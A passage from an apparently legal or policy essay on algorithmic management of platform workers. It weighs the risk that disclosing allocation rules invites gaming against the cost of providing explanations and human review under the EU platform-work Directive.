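People who know how a system works can try to manipulate it. This is a good reason to be careful about using the kind of explanation the Court suggested in allocation, since a precise "what if" can show people how far to exaggerate, as it did for Ben.

The risk depends on what people can fake. If the app assigns orders by distance, a courier who waits nearer to the restaurants is doing what the platform wants. Disclosure is riskier when the app relies on couriers' own claims about how heavy a bag they can carry. The Directive requires platforms to disclose the main factors and their relative importance, which helps a cheat less than exact thresholds would.

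Secrecy doesn't prevent strategic behaviour either. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A driver who doesn't know how much one refusal counts may assume the worst. If refusing an unsafe ride had no effect and the platform told her so, she could refuse it without risking her account.

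Organisations can also choose a rule that is harder to exploit. In the school procedure with lottery numbers, a family can't get a better place by listing schools in a false order, provided it can list as many as it likes. The authority can then publish the whole procedure without worrying that informed parents will cheat the others.

### Cost

Explanations and reviews take staff time. Suppose a platform has 10,000 couriers who each ask about one decision a month, and a contact person needs 20 minutes per request. Answering them would take about 3,300 hours a month, or roughly 21 full-time jobs. If every courier asked about ten orders a day for 20 days a month, there would be two million requests, too many for any platform to answer by hand.

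Software can explain most individual orders, as long as the reasons come from the actual calculation, and staff can handle disputed cases. The Directive reserves its strictest duties for decisions like suspensions. A hospital could similarly give each nurse a short automatic explanation with her rota and have a manager review the few rotas that cause real hardship.

Mistakes that go unreviewed also cost money, but the worker pays. A courier could lose two weeks' income to a mistaken suspension that a reviewer might have caught in 20 minutes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey may have attracted people with a grievance, so the figures may not hold for all platform workers.
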